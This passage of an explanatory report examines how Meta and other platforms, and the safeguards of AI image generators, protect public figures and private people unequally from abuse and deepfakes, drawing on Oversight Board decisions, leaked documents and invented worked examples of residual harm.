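# Unequal Protection in Content Moderation and Generative AI: Public Figures, Ordinary People and Who Bears the Remaining Harm

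## What does unequal protection mean?

Unequal protection means that online platforms and the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) tools protect some people from abuse better than others, or apply their rules more strictly to some people than to others. In content moderation, social media companies decide which posts and accounts break their rules and what to do about them. The makers of generative AI, software that produces pictures, video, speech or text on request, decide which requests their products will carry out. Both kinds of decision can depend on how well known a person is.

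A public figure is a person widely known through office, work or news coverage, and a private person is anyone else. Each company and legal system draws the line differently. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts four groups as public figures in its *Bullying and Harassment* policy: state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over one million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The policy also has an in-between class, "limited scope public figures", which includes people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous against their will.

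A protection tier is a level of safeguard, review or help that some people get and others do not, by written rule or in practice. The central question is who gets which tier, and who suffers the harm that gets past every safeguard. A related question is whether AI tools repeat a pattern that began in content moderation.

### How platforms moderate

Moderation has four stages: detection, review, enforcement and appeal. In the detection stage, software checks new posts against the rules and users report what they see. Of the content Meta acts on, software finds more than 90% before any user reports it for most types of violation, according to the company's *How technology detects violations*, as of October 2023. Harassment is harder to detect. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes it as "highly personal by nature" and gives that as the reason the company also relies on user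 reports. Software or a stranger may not recognize that a nickname or a doctored photograph is cruel to a particular person.

Software settles the clear cases and sends unclear ones to human reviewers. Reviewers cannot read everything, so Meta orders their queue by how severe the potential harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely the post is to break a rule. Enforcement can mean removing the post, putting a warning screen over it, limiting it to adults or disabling the account. Users can appeal by asking the company to look again. Meta is moving more of this work to AI systems but keeping people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026).

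Every stage produces errors, either false positives, which block something the rules allow, or false negatives, which miss something they forbid. Even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, learned that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, 99% accuracy would still mean about a million mistakes daily.

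A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Detection software typically scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and the company picks the score above which it acts. With a higher cutoff, it wrongly acts on fewer posts but misses more that break the rules. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing such a change in January 2025, when he said that filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down and that the company would wait for someone to report less serious violations. Waiting for reports also shifts work onto the people under attack, and some of them are much better able to do it than others.

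Recall is the share of forbidden items that a safeguard catches. Meta's 90% figure is the share of the items it acted on that software found, which is not recall. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that users post 1,000 forbidden items. Software finds 450, users report another 50, and nobody notices the remaining 500. Software found 90% of the items the company acted on, but its recall was 45%. Nobody can calculate recall from a company's removals alone, because they don't include the forbidden items that nobody noticed.

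### How an AI generator's safeguards work

An image generator can stop a harmful picture before it exists, which a platform cannot do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's image models, sets out a typical sequence:

- **Refusal.** Before a request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and turns down requests that break it.
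- **Prompt filter.** A separate monitoring model reads the text that does reach the image system.
- **Upload filter.** The monitor inspects any picture the user supplies. The system also weighs picture and text together, since an ordinary photograph and a mild-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
- **Output filter.** The monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

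For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs similar checks on the frames of the finished video and on a transcript of the audio.

False positives, such as a refused birthday card, and false negatives, such as a generated fake nude, carry over directly to generative AI. Recall needs more care because either the words or the picture can be harmful. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a paper on image editing, therefore uses separate block rates for harmless edits, edits with a harmful purpose, and neutral edits (such as improving the quality) of an unsafe picture. If a tool did well on harmful wording and badly on harmful pictures, a combined score would hide the difference.

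Adding safeguards can make a system refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this effect for an earlier image generator in the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the rules. With only the prompt and output filters running, the system scored 95.5% on avoiding forbidden output and 94.1% on not refusing legitimate requests. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, the safety score rose to 97.1% and the score for legitimate requests fell to 85.6%.

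Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, use the term "indexical sufficiency" for a model's ability to depict a particular person from its training data alone. A model trained on thousands of captioned photographs of a film star can draw the star from the name. For a private person, the user normally has to supply the face, either by uploading a photograph or by training an add-on to an open model. A filter that recognises famous names therefore protects the film star but not a schoolteacher, whose protection depends on what the tool lets users do with uploaded photographs of strangers.

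### Speakers and targets

People who say that platforms favour the famous may mean one of two things. One is speaker privilege, where platforms enforce their rules more gently or slowly against a favoured account's posts. The other is target protection, the safeguards for people who are depicted, impersonated or attacked.

Meta's rules protect some users' posts from removal more than others'. Cross-check is Meta's system of extra review before enforcement against selected accounts or posts. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that Meta removed most users' apparently rule-breaking posts at once, but left a listed user's post up while it waited for a further human review. Meta also has a newsworthiness allowance, which lets a rule-breaking post stay up where the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* reports 44 such decisions between June 2024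 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Meta does not presume that a politician's speech is newsworthy, and 44 decisions in a year are very few, but an elected official still has a better chance of this exception than an ordinary user does.

The same official can have speaker privilege and yet have weaker target protection than a private adult. Meta's bullying policy forbids claims about a private adult's sexual activity, except in criminal allegations, but has no such ban for an adult who is fully a public figure. Meta will also remove a post that curses a private adult, speculates about her love life or calls her a coward if she reports it, but the official has no equivalent right. Meta says this difference allows critical discussion of people in the news. The official keeps the protections that everyone has, including those against severe sexualised commentary and derogatory sexualised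 images.

Evidence about one is therefore not evidence about the other. For example, if a company was slow to remove a footballer's posts, we can't infer how quickly it removes fakes of him.

### Rule, enforcement and remedy

Protection can be unequal in the written rule, in its enforcement, or in the remedy after harm, and the three may not favor the same group.

On paper, Meta's bullying policy favours private people, but much of the extra protection for private adults depends on a report. For example, Meta removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" if the target, or someone authorised to act for them, says it is unwanted. (The policy bans derogatory sexualised images of anyone.) The reporting rule does not help a private person who never sees the image. Well-known people may have staff who search for such images, though the rule does not cover adult public figures.

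Enforcement can be unequal even when the rule is neutral and nobody at the company intends it. Meta's stated criteria for ordering its review queue include how fast content is being shared, but not fame. A fake of a celebrity usually spreads faster than a fake of a sixteen-year-old girl that thirty classmates pass around, so the girl's may wait longer for review unless its severity moves it up.

Remedy covers whatever a person can obtain afterwards, including removal, a correction, compensation or a prosecution. It matters more for synthetic images than it did for real ones. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes how an abuser can regenerate a fake, alter it and post it again after a platform has taken it down, while the victim may have to prove that it is false and pursue each new copy. Bariach and colleagues contrast public figures with private people. Public figures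 are harmed by having to deny in public things that never happened, but they do have an audience for the denial. Private people have no such forum and must petition platforms, which is often slow and brings little success.

### What faked likenesses do to people

A likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms into seven kinds: damage to reputation, sexual harm, child sexual abuse imagery, threats to security such as extortion and fraud, misrepresentation of a person's culture or identity, misinformation, and having to answer for something that never happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists many of the same harms by the abuser's purpose: defamation, psychological abuse (often of children), scams and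 blackmail. It separately discusses sexual content, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude imagery of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent.

Most of these harms begin when somebody distributes the fake, because its maker knows that it is false. But Bariach and colleagues treat making a fake sexual image of someone as a violation of that person's sexual privacy, even if nobody else ever sees it. Platforms can't prevent that harm by moderating posts, so only safeguards in the generator or further upstream can prevent it.

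### Residual harm

Residual harm is the harm that still occurs after all safeguards have acted. For one person over one year it is a product of three quantities:

residual harm = attempts × share not blocked × harm per success

An attempt is one effort to make or circulate a harmful fake of that person, however many tools the abuser tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get round a product's safeguards or find a tool that has none. A product that stops 98% of bad requests may therefore stop far fewer than 98% of determined abusers. An attempt also counts as blocked if the tool returns a harmless picture instead of refusing, an outcome OpenAI records separately in its tests.

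Here is an example in which every number is invented.

| | Public figures | Private people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,000 | 200 million |
| Attempts per person per year | 50 | 0.01 |
| Share blocked | 98% | 80% |
| Successes per person per year | 1 | 0.002 |
| Successes per year in all | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Public figures in this world are individually most at risk. Each runs 500 times the risk of a private person, despite much better safeguards. But most of the victims are private people, who suffer about 98% of the successful attacks.

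Weaker safeguards explain only part of the 40-to-1 gap in the totals. Each attempt against a private person is ten times as likely to succeed, but private people also face four times as many attempts in all (2 million against 500,000). If they had the same 98% block rate as public figures, there would still be 40,000 successful attempts against them a year, four times the public figures' total.

The same pattern occurs in medicine. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, contrasted a "high-risk" approach, which protects the most susceptible individuals, with one aimed at the whole population. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates his point that many people at small risk may produce more cases of disease than the few at high risk. It adds that treating high-risk people prevents more cases per person treated, which is also true of the invented figures.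 Raising one public figure's block rate from 80% to 98% prevents nine successful attempts a year, and the same improvement would have to cover 5,000 private people to prevent as many. A safeguard that costs money for each person it covers, such as a watch for one particular face, therefore does the most good per person if it starts with public figures. If a safeguard costs about the same however many people it covers, as a general filter on uploaded photographs might, the larger gain is among private people.

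A single average would hide the difference between the two groups. Across the whole invented population, the safeguards block about 84% of attempts, but that is not the rate for either group. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that measures of AI risk can "fail to account for differences in affected groups and contexts".

The table counts successes but not the harm from each, which depends on how far a fake spreads and how long it stays up. Fakes of famous people usually spread further. If each did 40 times the harm of a fake of a private person, the total harm to the two groups would be equal. But harm isn't necessarily proportional to views. A fake that reaches 200 people can do most of its damage if they are the victim's family, classmates and employer.

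Fraud further complicates the count because the person whose face appears may not be the one who loses money. When a fake of a well-known investor recommends a bogus scheme, most of the money lost belongs to private people. Blocking the fake protects both them and the investor, but a tally based only on who appears in the picture would record the whole loss as harm to a public figure.

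## How do platforms treat prominent and high-paying accounts?

The best-documented case of speaker privilege is cross-check, Meta's system of extra review. Meta started it in 2013, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. It drew little attention until September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes from one of them, a 2019 internal review: the company's favoritism was "not publicly defensible", and "these people can violate our standards without any consequences".

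The Oversight Board then investigated for more than a year and published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022. The opinion is still the fullest account of how the system worked. The Board is independent, but Meta funds it and supplied most of its figures. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and did not answer five. It also refused to hand over the list of favored accounts, citing privacy. After almost five months it sent a version without names, which gave each account's type and, for some, a country and language. The opinion is strong evidence about procedures and delays, since Meta had little reason to invent unflattering facts about itself, but it is weaker evidence about who benefited, since the Board never saw the names.

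### Who was on the lists

Early Response Secondary Review (ERSR) covers everything posted by accounts on Meta's lists. Meta renamed it Sensitive Entity Secondary Review (SSR) in April 2024. General Secondary Review (GSR), which Meta introduced in 2021, can cover anyone's posts.

According to Meta, about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the lists in October 2021. They included politicians and government bodies, publishers, celebrities, human rights defenders, people caught up in major news events, and accounts that Meta had often punished by mistake. Meta also listed "advertisers of high value", partly to protect its revenue. A business could qualify by spending, or bringing in, a certain amount of money across Meta's apps.

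Meta also considered how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company. Its most serious tag, "extremely high severity", meant a complaint would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Oversight Board concluded that a key purpose of ERSR was to avoid provoking people who could reach senior executives or start a public controversy.

Some groups got onto the lists much more easily than others. A dedicated team made sure all eligible government officials and organizations were enrolled. Meta had no comprehensive system for enrolling journalists and human rights defenders, and their inclusion depended on whether an employee who knew the country thought of them. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account. Meta then restricted this to a designated group, but in 2022 one member of that group could still add an account without anyone else's approval.

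The lists also favored rich countries. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content reviewed through ERSR. Meta also earned the most per user there, about three times as much as in Europe and 12 times as much as in Asia-Pacific. The Board read this as a sign that money shaped the system. Part of the gap may exist because many globally famous people and companies are American, but that wouldn't explain why Meta had no systematic way to find endangered journalists elsewhere.

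### Up to five reviews before enforcement

A post from a listed account could go through five reviews before Meta acted on it:

1. Software or a human reviewer flags the post.
2. A regional team that knows the local language and context looks at it.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in Meta's policies, reviews it. This is the first stage at which anyone can authorize enforcement.
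4. The same team may consult policy specialists and the public policy, communications and legal teams.
5. In rare cases the decision goes to Meta's global leadership.

The process ended as soon as a reviewer at any stage found the post acceptable, so the platform could remove it only if every reviewer agreed that it broke the rules.

This stopping rule makes Meta much less likely to remove harmless posts but much more likely to keep posts that break its rules. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that a flagged post gets only the two extra reviews at stages 2 and 3. Meta removes a harmless post only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A post that breaks the rules stays up permanently if either reviewer is wrong, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). With four extra reviews, the chance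 of removing a harmless post falls to 0.01%, but the chance of keeping one that breaks the rules rises to 34%. Both effects were probably smaller in practice because the reviewers' errors were not independent. The Early Response Team had no regional or language expertise of its own and relied on the regional team's translations and notes.

Listed accounts also had access to exceptions that most users never got. The Early Response Team could apply rules that require context, the newsworthiness allowance, and a "spirit of the policy" allowance for posts that break the letter of a rule but not its purpose. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified as needing enforcement reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check, while posts from listed accounts always reached them before Meta took any action. Meta maintains that cross-check reviewers apply the same Community Standards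 as other reviewers. The Oversight Board called such statements misleading, because users can't benefit from an exception that the person reviewing their post has no power to apply.

When a government asked Meta to take something down, a specialized team could act immediately, even against a listed account. The usual delay in removing these accounts' posts was therefore Meta's choice.

### Delays and the Neymar case

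Meta's target for the regional team's review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. In Meta's data for March 2021 to February 2022, the mean time for the whole process, up to a final ERSR decision, was more than five days. The mean was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one item stayed in the queue for 222 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so the typical post may have waited less. The Board later asked Meta to publish medians as well.

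Throughout this time the post stayed fully visible, and other users could like and share it. Meta told the Board that "most views happen when content is fresh". A post removed after five days may already have reached nearly all of its potential audience. Meta said it prioritized severe cases and that the backlog was content it had assessed as probably low in severity.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, had posted non-consensual intimate imagery of another person on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Guardian, the video was online for over a day, and an internal Meta review found that people had viewed it 56 million times before its removal. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The Oversight Board found it difficult to understand how, if Meta was prioritizing at all, such a post on an account with more than 100 million followers had not gone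 to the front of the queue.

The punishment was also unusually light. Meta confirmed to the Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but it only removed the content. Meta later announced a deal with Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The Board mentions the deal but has no evidence that it influenced the decision, and the order of events doesn't show that it did.

The number of views comes from press reports about a leaked document, while the facts about the penalty come from Meta. One case can't show how often famous users escaped a penalty. When the Board asked, Meta said it had no statistically significant data comparing penalties for cross-checked and other accounts. Neymar's post was up for much less time than the average ERSR case but still reached tens of millions of people, so even a short delay can do a lot of damage. The person in the video had weaker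 target protection because the person who posted it had speaker privilege.

### What an overturn rate can show

Meta judged cross-check mainly by its overturn rate, the percentage of reviewed posts that Meta first identified as breaking the rules but then found acceptable. The rate for ERSR ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. The rate for GSR was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May of that year.

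If 1,000 posts from listed accounts are flagged and the final decisions are correct, an overturn rate of 90% means that the extra review saves 900 harmless posts from removal and leaves 100 forbidden ones up while they await review. At 30%, it saves 300 and leaves 700 up. As the rate changes over time, the same system can look like a sensible protection for free expression or a way of prolonging violations. Meta said that it wanted a high rate, since a low one would mean that it was "cross-checking the wrong content". The Board pointed out that Meta nevertheless gave its strongest protection to the ERSR accounts, whose rate was not consistently high.

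The assumption that the final decisions are correct may not hold. A reviewer who is afraid of offending a head of state will overturn more flags, which raises the overturn rate even though the decisions are worse. Meta could detect this only by having independent reviewers check a sample of final decisions without knowing who posted the content. The Oversight Board received no information showing that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The Board had already asked Meta in May 2021 to publish the relative error rates.

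Meta's software picks posts for GSR partly because they seem to have been flagged by mistake, so the overturn rate for GSR should be much higher than the rate among all flagged posts. It is therefore not a good estimate of how often Meta wrongly removes posts in general.

### Extra review for everyone else

General Secondary Review (GSR) is the part of cross-check that could reduce the inequality. The cross-check ranker scores each flagged post on how sensitive the topic and account are, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be a mistake, and how many people the post will probably reach. Meta holds back enforcement on high-scoring posts and queues them for another human review.

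An ordinary user's post can qualify, but a prominent user's post is still more likely to, because the ranker gives the most weight to the sensitivity of the topic and of the account. Account sensitivity depends largely on the ERSR lists and partly on how much internal trouble a mistake would cause.

The larger problem in 2022 was a shortage of reviewers. The regional teams had to review ERSR posts first and used whatever time was left for GSR posts. If nobody reviewed a GSR post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty and the post came down. An ERSR post could stay up for months while it waited for review.

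Most of the GSR posts that people reviewed were acceptable, so many of the unreviewed ones probably were too, though perhaps a somewhat smaller proportion, because reviewers saw the highest-ranked posts first. The Oversight Board still thought it highly likely that Meta was removing a significant number of legitimate posts that its own software had flagged as probable mistakes. The shortage of reviewers therefore let listed users' rule-breaking posts stay up longer and led to the removal of ordinary users' posts that broke no rules.

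### Technical corrections

Both forms of cross-check delay enforcement, but a "technical correction" cancels it. Before Meta acts on a flagged post, its systems check whether the account has an exemption for that kind of violation. If it does, the exemption blocks almost all enforcement by software or reviewers. Public reports have called this practice whitelisting.

In 2022 Meta applied about a thousand of these corrections a day. It first said that they mainly concerned two groups of violations (spam or inauthentic behavior, and impersonation), and later said that four corrections were active. Meta has since given the example of reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off the spam filter, and an exemption for them is easy to defend.

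Earlier, different teams could each exempt the same account without knowing about the others' exemptions. Meta admitted that some accounts had ended up protected from many kinds of enforcement, which it described as inadvertent. It did not tell the Board how many accounts had benefited, or what kind. This broad protection is the closest thing in the opinion to the 2019 internal review's claim that some people could break the rules without consequences. For most listed accounts, it is more accurate to say that consequences were delayed and less likely.

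### Meta's defense and the Board's reply

Meta defends cross-check mainly on the grounds that it makes about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so mistakes are inevitable, and some matter more than others. If Meta wrongly removes a government's warning during a natural disaster, millions of people may miss it. Meta also says that cross-check protects journalists in conflict zones, dissidents, and people whose opponents organize mass reports against them. Prominent accounts plausibly attract more false reports than ordinary ones, so without some correction Meta might treat them worse than other users.

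The Board accepted much of this, agreeing that a platform of this size needs ways to catch wrongful removals and that some accounts, including those of public officials and journalists, should be on a list. It had itself overturned removals of an Indigenous artist's work and of a post about breast cancer symptoms. Platformer noted that the Board treated secondary review as a practical necessity, although the mere existence of such review had outraged some observers a year earlier.

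The Oversight Board disagreed with Meta about whom the system served. Meta spoke of journalists and marginalized communities, but its criteria were clear for officials and business partners and vague for everyone else. Meta also told the Board that, "due to the perception of censorship", avoiding wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of forbidden posts. The Board concluded that cross-check appeared to be "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights. It objected to Meta presenting a program built around business interests as a human rights measure, but not to Meta pursuing those interests.

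The Board also replied that errors at scale affect all users, so the remedy should benefit all of them. The overturn rates for GSR support this. If 70% to 80% of the posts Meta's software flags are harmless, more reviewers for that queue would save many legitimate posts by ordinary people. Whether lists like these can be fair depends on who is on them and what happens to a post while it awaits review.

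### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 non-binding recommendations. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's response in a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021). Meta said it would carry out 11 recommendations fully and 15 partly, consider one, and take no action on five. The table shows some of the most important recommendations.

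| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer in 2023 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons | Partly | In progress; Meta is now "assessing feasibility" |
| Act at once on potentially severe violations | Fully | Complete |
| Stop running cross-check with a backlog | Fully | Complete |
| Drop accounts that keep breaking the rules | Partly | Complete |
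| Let users apply to join the lists | Refused | Closed |
| Publicly mark officials, business partners and other listed public figures | Refused | Closed |
| Publish how many views forbidden posts gain during review | Refused | Closed |
| Publish regular statistics on cross-check | Partly | In progress |

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status page updated in June 2026, lists 11 of the 32 recommendations as complete, 16 as in progress and five as refused. The page seems to be out of date, because Meta's report on the second half of 2025 had already marked two of those 16 as complete and listed only eight as still in progress.

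The Board wanted accounts removed from the list for repeated violations. Meta replied that the number of violations alone was not enough reason to remove an account, but that it would use the number to decide which accounts to audit sooner. The Board also wanted decisions about content of public interest to be free of business considerations. Meta answered that such considerations would always be inherent in its operations and promised to refine its safeguards against bias. It now counts both recommendations as "complete", meaning it has done what it agreed to do, which may be less than the Board asked for.

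Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly, citing security. It said a label would show hackers which accounts to steal and might encourage the owners to test the limits of its rules. The Board had already considered the hacking risk and thought Meta could deal with it through stronger account security. For similar reasons, Meta doesn't tell people they are on a list. People can use a form to ask to be left off, but Meta won't confirm whether they were ever on one.

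There is also evidence that Meta has improved. The Oversight Board has reported that Meta cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. Meta says it already removes some "extremely high severity" content while a review is pending, the kind of measure that could have limited the damage in the Neymar case. Meta also says most cross-check reviews now go through GSR.

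Meta was still changing cross-check in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 it asked the Board how it could extend the system to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. Majority voting doesn't favor keeping posts up, as the ERSR process does by letting a single reviewer keep a post up. Regional staff can now nominate accounts for the lists before elections and similar events, and can flag persistent rule-breakers for removal from the lists. In January 2026 Meta partly accepted two further recommendations, to enroll more journalists in countries that repress the press and to give priority in GSR to decisions about taking down whole pages.

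Outsiders still lack current data. At the end of 2025, Meta said its systems could produce key measures of the kind the Board had requested, but that it was still validating them and would then decide how to share them. The published figures for delays and overturn rates are about four years old. The average wait is probably shorter now that the backlog is gone, but nobody outside Meta can say by how much, or whether listed accounts still get more lenient decisions.

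### High-spending advertisers

The evidence on paid advertisements comes from a different leak, which Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in November 2025 in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. According to one internal document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. According to others, some larger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

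Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If those systems correctly gave each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance, about 90 would be frauds, but Meta would ban none of the 100, to avoid banning the ten or so honest ones. That threshold is very cautious for fraud, since missed cases mainly harm the people who see the advertisements. But it isn't in itself evidence of unequal treatment, because it could apply equally to a large company and a one-person shop.

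The gap between eight flags and 500 strikes is evidence of unequal treatment, but it overstates the inequality if large advertisers run many more advertisements. An account with 500 strikes from 100,000 advertisements has a violation rate of 0.5%, while one with eight from 20 has a rate of 40%. A fair rule might well tolerate more strikes from the larger account. The two numbers also come from different documents and may not count the same thing. Still, 500 strikes is a lot of suspected violations for any account to accumulate and stay active, and a rule could allow for the number of advertisements without considering how valuable the customer is to Meta.

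Meta objected that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of its work against fraud. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. These figures suggest that Meta was acting against fraud, but they don't show whether it was more lenient with big spenders. Leaked documents are good evidence of what staff wrote and which thresholds they used or discussed, but weaker evidence of how often high-spending accounts actually escaped bans. No body like the Oversight Board has examined the practice with Meta's cooperation.

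### YouTube, TikTok and X

Evidence about other platforms is much thinner, and no outside body has investigated any of them as the Oversight Board investigated Meta. In August 2019 the Washington Post interviewed 11 current and former YouTube moderators, who said the company punished its most popular and lucrative creators more leniently than others. YouTube replied that it had stricter standards for creators who earn advertising money than for ordinary users. Both may be true, since a company can set stricter rules for these creators and then hesitate to enforce them. The moderators saw only part of the process, so their statements can't establish how common the exceptions were.

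The main evidence about TikTok is a leaked recording of an internal meeting. Forbes reported in 2022 that staff in the meeting described separate moderation for accounts with more than five million followers, and that one said these accounts got a bit more leniency. TikTok denied being more lenient towards accounts with many followers. The employee's remark suggests that it was, at least at the time, though separate moderation alone would not show that.

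From June 2019, Twitter (now X) had published criteria for leaving up rule-breaking posts by prominent officials. The post had to come from a government official or candidate with a verified account and more than 100,000 followers, and Twitter had to judge that the public had an interest in seeing it. Twitter hid such posts behind a notice and stopped its algorithms from promoting them. This privilege was more limited than ERSR, under which posts stayed fully visible. Twitter could still suspend officials, and in January 2021 it permanently suspended Donald Trump while he was president. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so the older policy is weak evidence of how X treats prominent accounts today.

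## Whose likeness do platforms look for and protect?

Cross-check affects how quickly Meta acts against people who post. Meta's bullying policy covers the people whom posts attack, and its written rules mostly favor private people. Until May 2019, the bullying rules did not apply to public figures, although a separate harassment policy did. The company then merged the two policies and began removing severe attacks on public figures as well. In 2021, it gave activists and journalists more protection by counting them as "involuntary" public figures. According to Insurance Journal (2021), the company did this because they were in the public eye for their work rather than their public personas.

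Today Meta removes calls for a private adult's death, but it removes the same post about a senator only if the poster purposefully exposed the senator to it, for instance with a tag. The same exposure requirement applies to posts that mock a public figure's medical condition or claim that they have a sexually transmitted infection. Meta also forbids sexualizing a private adult, whether or not she complains, but it removes such posts about a public figure only after the target or an authorized representative confirms that they are unwanted.

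Before Meta can apply its rules to a sexual deepfake, however, it has to find the fake and often has to work out whether it shows a real person who did not consent. Both are easier when the person is famous. Two Oversight Board decisions, from 2024 and 2026, show how this can reverse the advantage that private people have under the written rules.

### Two public figures and a matching bank

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) deals with two AI-made nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta's software automatically removed the image resembling the American, but the other stayed up until the Board took up the case.

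The difference came from a matching bank. When human reviewers find that an image breaks the rules, Meta can convert it into a hash, a string of data that identifies the image, and store the hash in a bank. Software then finds and removes other copies. Meta's specialists had already removed the fake of the American woman once, and the company had added its hash to the bank. When another user posted the same image in a Facebook group for AI creations, the software removed it without anyone having to report it.

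The fake image of the Indian woman appeared on an Instagram account that shared only AI-made images of Indian women. A user reported it as pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The user then took the case to the Oversight Board. Meta decided it had been wrong and removed the image only after the Board selected the case. It didn't add the image to its bank for detecting copies until the Board asked why it hadn't.

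Meta said it learned from media reports that the American image was spreading, and that there were no such reports about the Indian one. It also said that internal teams must generally approve additions to a bank, because banking can lead to too many removals. That caution is reasonable, since one mistaken entry could remove every copy of a legitimate picture. But it meant that which woman got automatic protection depended partly on press coverage.

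Both women were public figures, so these cases don't directly compare famous and private people. The Board itself inferred that a private person must either put up with copies of a faked nude or search for them and report each one, because journalists seldom report on such fakes of private people. The inference seems sound to the extent that Meta relies on news coverage, but the cases don't show how often it does.

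The 48-hour rule was neutral as written. Meta told the Board that the rule could close reports of anything except child sexual abuse material if Meta's software detected no high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviewed them in time. The system also closed an appeal from the user who had posted the American fake. But the American image was already down, so the missed review did not harm the person shown, while the missed reviews of the Indian image kept it online.

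### A private woman who did not report

*Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, concerns a private woman. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day Meta's software flagged it as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritize it for human review. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, and one appealed when Meta did nothing. No human reviewed the reports or the appeal.

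That user then told the Board that the video was AI-made and impersonated a friend. The friend had already closed her account, and the poster was still making sexualized content from her image. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists reviewed the video and left it up for adults only. The Board ordered its removal about nine months after it was posted.

Meta's decision turned on consent. Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, an image counts as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only if it is non-commercial and produced in a private setting, and if it shows someone nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose or act. There must also be at least one signal that the person did not consent to sharing it:

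- a vengeful context, such as a caption or comment
- an independent source, such as a police record, a media report or a survivor's representative
- a report from the person depicted, or from someone with the same name

Meta told the Oversight Board that the woman's clothing met this policy's definition of near nudity and that it would have removed the video if she had reported it. The company said that without her report, it had no indication that she was "a real person".

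Meta also bans derogatory sexualized fakes without requiring proof of non-consent, but it found the video not explicit enough for that rule. Its NCII rule defines near nudity more broadly, because abusive images often show people in underwear at home, and requires a signal of non-consent so that harmless pictures stay up. A fake nude can therefore come down without any word from its target, while removing a fake in underwear may depend entirely on that signal. The two images from 2024 were nudes, so the decisions differ partly because of how explicit the images were, and only partly because of how well known the women were.

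Meta said its signals of non-consent apply equally to public figures and everyone else, and its written policy does have one list for all. But a private person can seldom count on a media report to show that she didn't consent. She can go to the police, but then depends on them to act, and the Board thought survivors' organizations were unlikely to be enough for first-time victims. It concluded that a private person could, in effect, establish non-consent only by reporting the image herself. The woman in this case no longer had an account she could use to watch for such posts.

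Reviewers also find it harder to tell whether a stranger in an image is real. They can recognize a film star, and the caption will often name her, but a stranger might be invented, because AI tools can produce convincing pictures of people who don't exist. This is the best argument for Meta's caution, since a sexual image of an invented adult impersonates no one. The Board answered that reviewers should look in captions, comments and page titles for clues that the person is real. It said that if there are none and the poster has disclosed using AI, reviewers may reasonably conclude that the person is invented.

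The friend had the information that Meta lacked, but the reports reached Meta only as complaints about pornography. Meta had a special form that included "deepfake intimate imagery" as a category, but at the time of the decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it.

### Who may report for somebody else?

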